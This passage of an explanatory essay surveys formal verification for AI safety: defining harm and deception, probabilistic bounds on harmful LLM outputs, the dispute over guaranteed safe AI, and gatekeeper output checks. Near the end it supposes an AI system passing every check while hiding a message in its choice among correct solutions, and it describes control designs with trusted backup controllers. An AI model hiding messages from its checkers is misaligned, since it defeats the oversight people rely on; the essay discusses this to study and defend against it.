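Dalrymple and colleagues also consider the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on who receives it and what they do with it, so a definition based on outcomes needs a very detailed world model. A definition could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but the verifier needs a reliable way to find out what the chatbot believes. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm.

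Deception raises the same problems. Someone who says something false but believes it isn't lying, and a true statement can deceive by leaving something out. Forbidding all false statements is easier to formalise but hard to satisfy. Panigrahy and Sharan, in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, call a system accurate if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer, and trusted if people assume it is accurate. Under these strict definitions, an accurate and trusted system cannot always match or exceed human ability.

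A developer can replace "harm" with something measurable, such as the presence of certain words. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that such a proxy may match human judgement in ordinary cases but stop matching it once a capable system optimises for the proxy. A valid proof about the proxy would then be misleading about harm.

### From one token to a whole answer

Even a precise definition would usually concern a whole answer, which a model produces in a loop. In model-checking terms, each state is the text so far, and each step runs the network once and adds a token. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, define harm so that once a text is harmful, every continuation is too. This makes the absence of harm a safety property, like the lock rule.

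The model reads only a limited number of tokens at a time, so it has a finite number of states, as a chip does. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁶⁰¹ possible answers of 128 tokens. To avoid checking each one, a verifier would need something like a loop invariant, a set of texts that contains the prompt but no harmful text, and that the model can't leave by generating another token. For the loop that computes Fibonacci numbers, "a and b are at least 0" was enough. It's hard to see what formula could describe such a set of English texts.

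In exact arithmetic, a language model that samples at random from its full vocabulary can produce any text, because softmax gives every token a positive probability. The claim that it never produces a certain text is therefore false. A guarantee has to limit the probability of harm instead, or apply to a sampling method that excludes unlikely tokens.

### Bounds on the probability of harm

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, applied a standard probabilistic model checker to generated text. Their tool, LLMChecker, works as follows:

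1. Start with a fixed opening text and compute the probabilities of the next token.
2. Keep the likeliest tokens until they reach a chosen share of the probability, such as 80 percent, or a maximum number, such as 15. Send all the remaining probability to a single end state.
3. Repeat this for each resulting text, up to a fixed length.
4. Score every text with an automatic method, such as counting male and female terms, and let the model checker compute the probability of reaching a certain score.

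One test used the opening "The player won because". With the limits above and five new tokens, Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, gave 255,085 states, which took more than 13 hours to build and check. Its text leaned towards male terms with a probability of 3.65 percent and towards female terms with a probability of 0.30 percent. Both figures were zero for Gemma-7B, but only because it produced no useful text from this opening. Another test used the opening words of the novel *Lolita*. Within five tokens, Gemma-7B produced text very close to the original with a probability of 33 percent, and the smaller Gemma-2B with a probability of 6 percent.

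These figures are exact only for the tokens the tool keeps. If it keeps 80 percent of the probability at each of five steps, it covers 0.8⁵, or 33 percent, of the total probability. The 3.65 percent is then a lower bound, and the true figure could be as high as 71 percent. Treating the end state as a violation would give a sound but very loose upper bound. The results also apply to only one opening. When Gross and colleagues replaced "player" with other words, male-leaning text was much more likely with "athlete" or "champ" than with "contestant" or "jock".

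Nazeri and colleagues look for rare harmful answers to a fixed prompt. Their method treats all possible answers as a tree that branches at every token. Before the search, it compares the network's internal vectors for 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers to find a direction associated with harm. It then explores branches that are fairly likely and whose vectors point in that direction. Whenever a branch becomes harmful, the method adds that branch's probability to a running total. The total can't exceed the true probability of harm, because it includes only answers the model can give. If the vectors are a poor guide, the search is less productive, but the total is still a valid lower bound.

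In one test, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B was asked for the ingredients of an explosive. After generating 1,000 tokens, the search had proved that the probability of a harmful answer was at least 4 × 10⁻⁷. For Microsoft's Phi-4 and a milder version of the question, the lower bound was 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Ordinary sampling with the same number of tokens found no harmful answers from either model. The search also found that one model gave harmful answers after the unlikely token "IAA". Developers can use such examples in further training.

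But a lower bound on the probability of harm can only show that a model is unsafe. For the upper bound, Nazeri and colleagues use a standard statistical formula: if none of n independent answers is harmful, the probability of harm is at most 1 − 0.025^(1/n), with 95 percent confidence. This gave 5.2 percent for Llama and 26.4 percent for Phi-4. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about 3.7 million harmless answers in a row for that one prompt. The tree search could in principle also give a sound upper bound by adding up the probabilities of harmless answers, but these would have to total 99.9999 percent to bring the bound down to one in a million.

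| Method | What it covers | Result | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMChecker | one opening, the next 2 to 10 tokens | probability among the tokens kept | the scoring method and the limits on tokens |
| Tree search | one prompt, answers of up to 128 tokens | lower bound on harm | the test for harm and the sampling settings |
| Random sampling | the same | upper bound on harm, with 95% confidence | the same, and independent samples |

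All three also assume that the deployed model gives the same probabilities as the tested one, although rounding can change them. The weakest assumption is that the test for harm correctly identifies harmful answers. In the two experiments on explosives, an answer counted as harmful if it contained any of three chemical names. This test would count a refusal that mentioned one of the names and miss full instructions that used none of them. One answer it counted as harmful listed the explosive itself, under another name, as the first ingredient.

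### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers think powerful AI systems should need a formal guarantee before deployment. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, call this the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence. Their main reason is that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false statement or do what is provably impossible. Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, propose a framework made up of a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. They argue that tests alone can't establish safety, since an adversary may find an input that the testers missed.

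Doubts about this are older than either paper. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who was unconvinced that "provably safe" general AI is feasible and pointed out that a revision of physics could make such a proof irrelevant. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that proofs apply to symbols and not to the world. Engineers formally verified software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars, but by one estimate software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions, and the proof didn't cover the rest. Dickson adds that a user can't easily tell whether the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes.

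In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the software researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools. He also argues that using a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the world model matches reality.

Supporters reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit. In a comment on Dickson's post, Martinez Suñe points out that the framework doesn't require a failure rate of zero, since a specification can allow a small probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues show how the guarantee could account for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This bound falls quickly as n grows. With an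 error rate of one in 1,000, a property proved for 1,000 steps is guaranteed to hold with a probability of only about 37 percent.

The most detailed reply is Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Ammann, a co-author of the framework, argues that a world model can be imprecise as long as it over-approximates what can happen. Dickson had written that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating a human body for years, while a leading simulation in 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Ammann answers that a guarantee requires much less than a prediction. It would be enough to show that none of the virus's proteins can get it into a human cell, and this requires modelling only a tiny patch of the cell's surface for each pair of proteins. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, which is the usual drawback of over-approximation,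 and Ammann concedes that it is too hard for current tools. It also doesn't cover another danger Dickson mentions, that someone could insert harmful DNA directly into human cells.

Hatfield-Dodds replied that it was "risible" to claim that anyone could build useful over-approximations of this kind. Another commenter asked how to over-approximate human psychology. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling a person as a free choice from a set of possible behaviours, as SDV's stubs model Windows functions. This works for a Windows function that can only succeed or fail, but a person can react to an answer in countless ways, and a model that allows all of them will cause false alarms about almost any answer.

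The two sides disagree less about language models than their titles suggest. Ammann recommends the approach for systems such as electrical grids and supply chains, but doesn't consider it promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open for a formal definition of safety. In a comment on the same post, Omohundro agrees that verifying the inside of a transformer is unlikely to be practical. Hatfield-Dodds's main complaint is that supporters cite narrow, well-understood systems to argue that guarantees are feasible, but general AI to argue that they are necessary. That criticism seems fair when applied to conversation, but it has less force against the proposal to verify what a model produces.

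### Verifying the output instead of the model

Omohundro's alternative is a gatekeeper, a simple program between an AI system and the world. The AI system must supply a solution and a proof that it meets a specification. The gatekeeper checks the proof and blocks the solution if the proof fails. It never has to analyse the network, so the network's size doesn't matter. The British research agency ARIA has funded work on this idea. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis*, first published in 2024 and since revised, set out to show that advanced AI can be economically useful under such guarantees.

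Code is the most obvious application. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a language model that translates a program from C into Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors. The specification requires that both programs behave the same way and that the new one lack certain kinds of security flaws. The proof concerns an ordinary program, so the methods developed for drivers apply, and the model can supply the invariants that SLAM had to discover. Engineers have already verified a complete operating-system kernel, seL4, though with a lot of manual work. Ammann expects AI systems to automate much of that work, and AI systems have already written long computer-checked proofs in mathematics. Dickson expected AI to help with proofs but saw much less evidence that it would help with world models and specifications.

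Plans are harder to verify because they need a world model, but the proof can cover a short period. Ammann describes a design with two controllers, an advanced one and a simple, trusted backup. Before each step, a checker tests whether the backup could return the system to safety after the next two steps. If not, the backup takes over. The advanced controller can then be a network that nobody understands, as long as the world model is reliable for two steps and the backup works.

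An AI system could still pass every check while hiding a message in its choice among several correct solutions. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the solution is the only correct one. The system can then only give that solution or decline to answer, which conveys at most one bit of information.

None of this covers requests without a formal specification, such as summarising a report or advising a patient. Hatfield-Dodds expects machine learning to remain better than verified software at many such tasks, so their risks would need another solution. A user can also make a verified tool part of an unverified system by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and carrying that action out.

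The specification can also leave the hardest judgement to people. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed that machines that make DNA should need a proof of safety, and Hatfield-Dodds objected that such a proof would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replied that the proof need only show that the machine makes no sequence outside an approved list. That proof needs no biology, but a biosafety board would still have to decide which sequences to approve.
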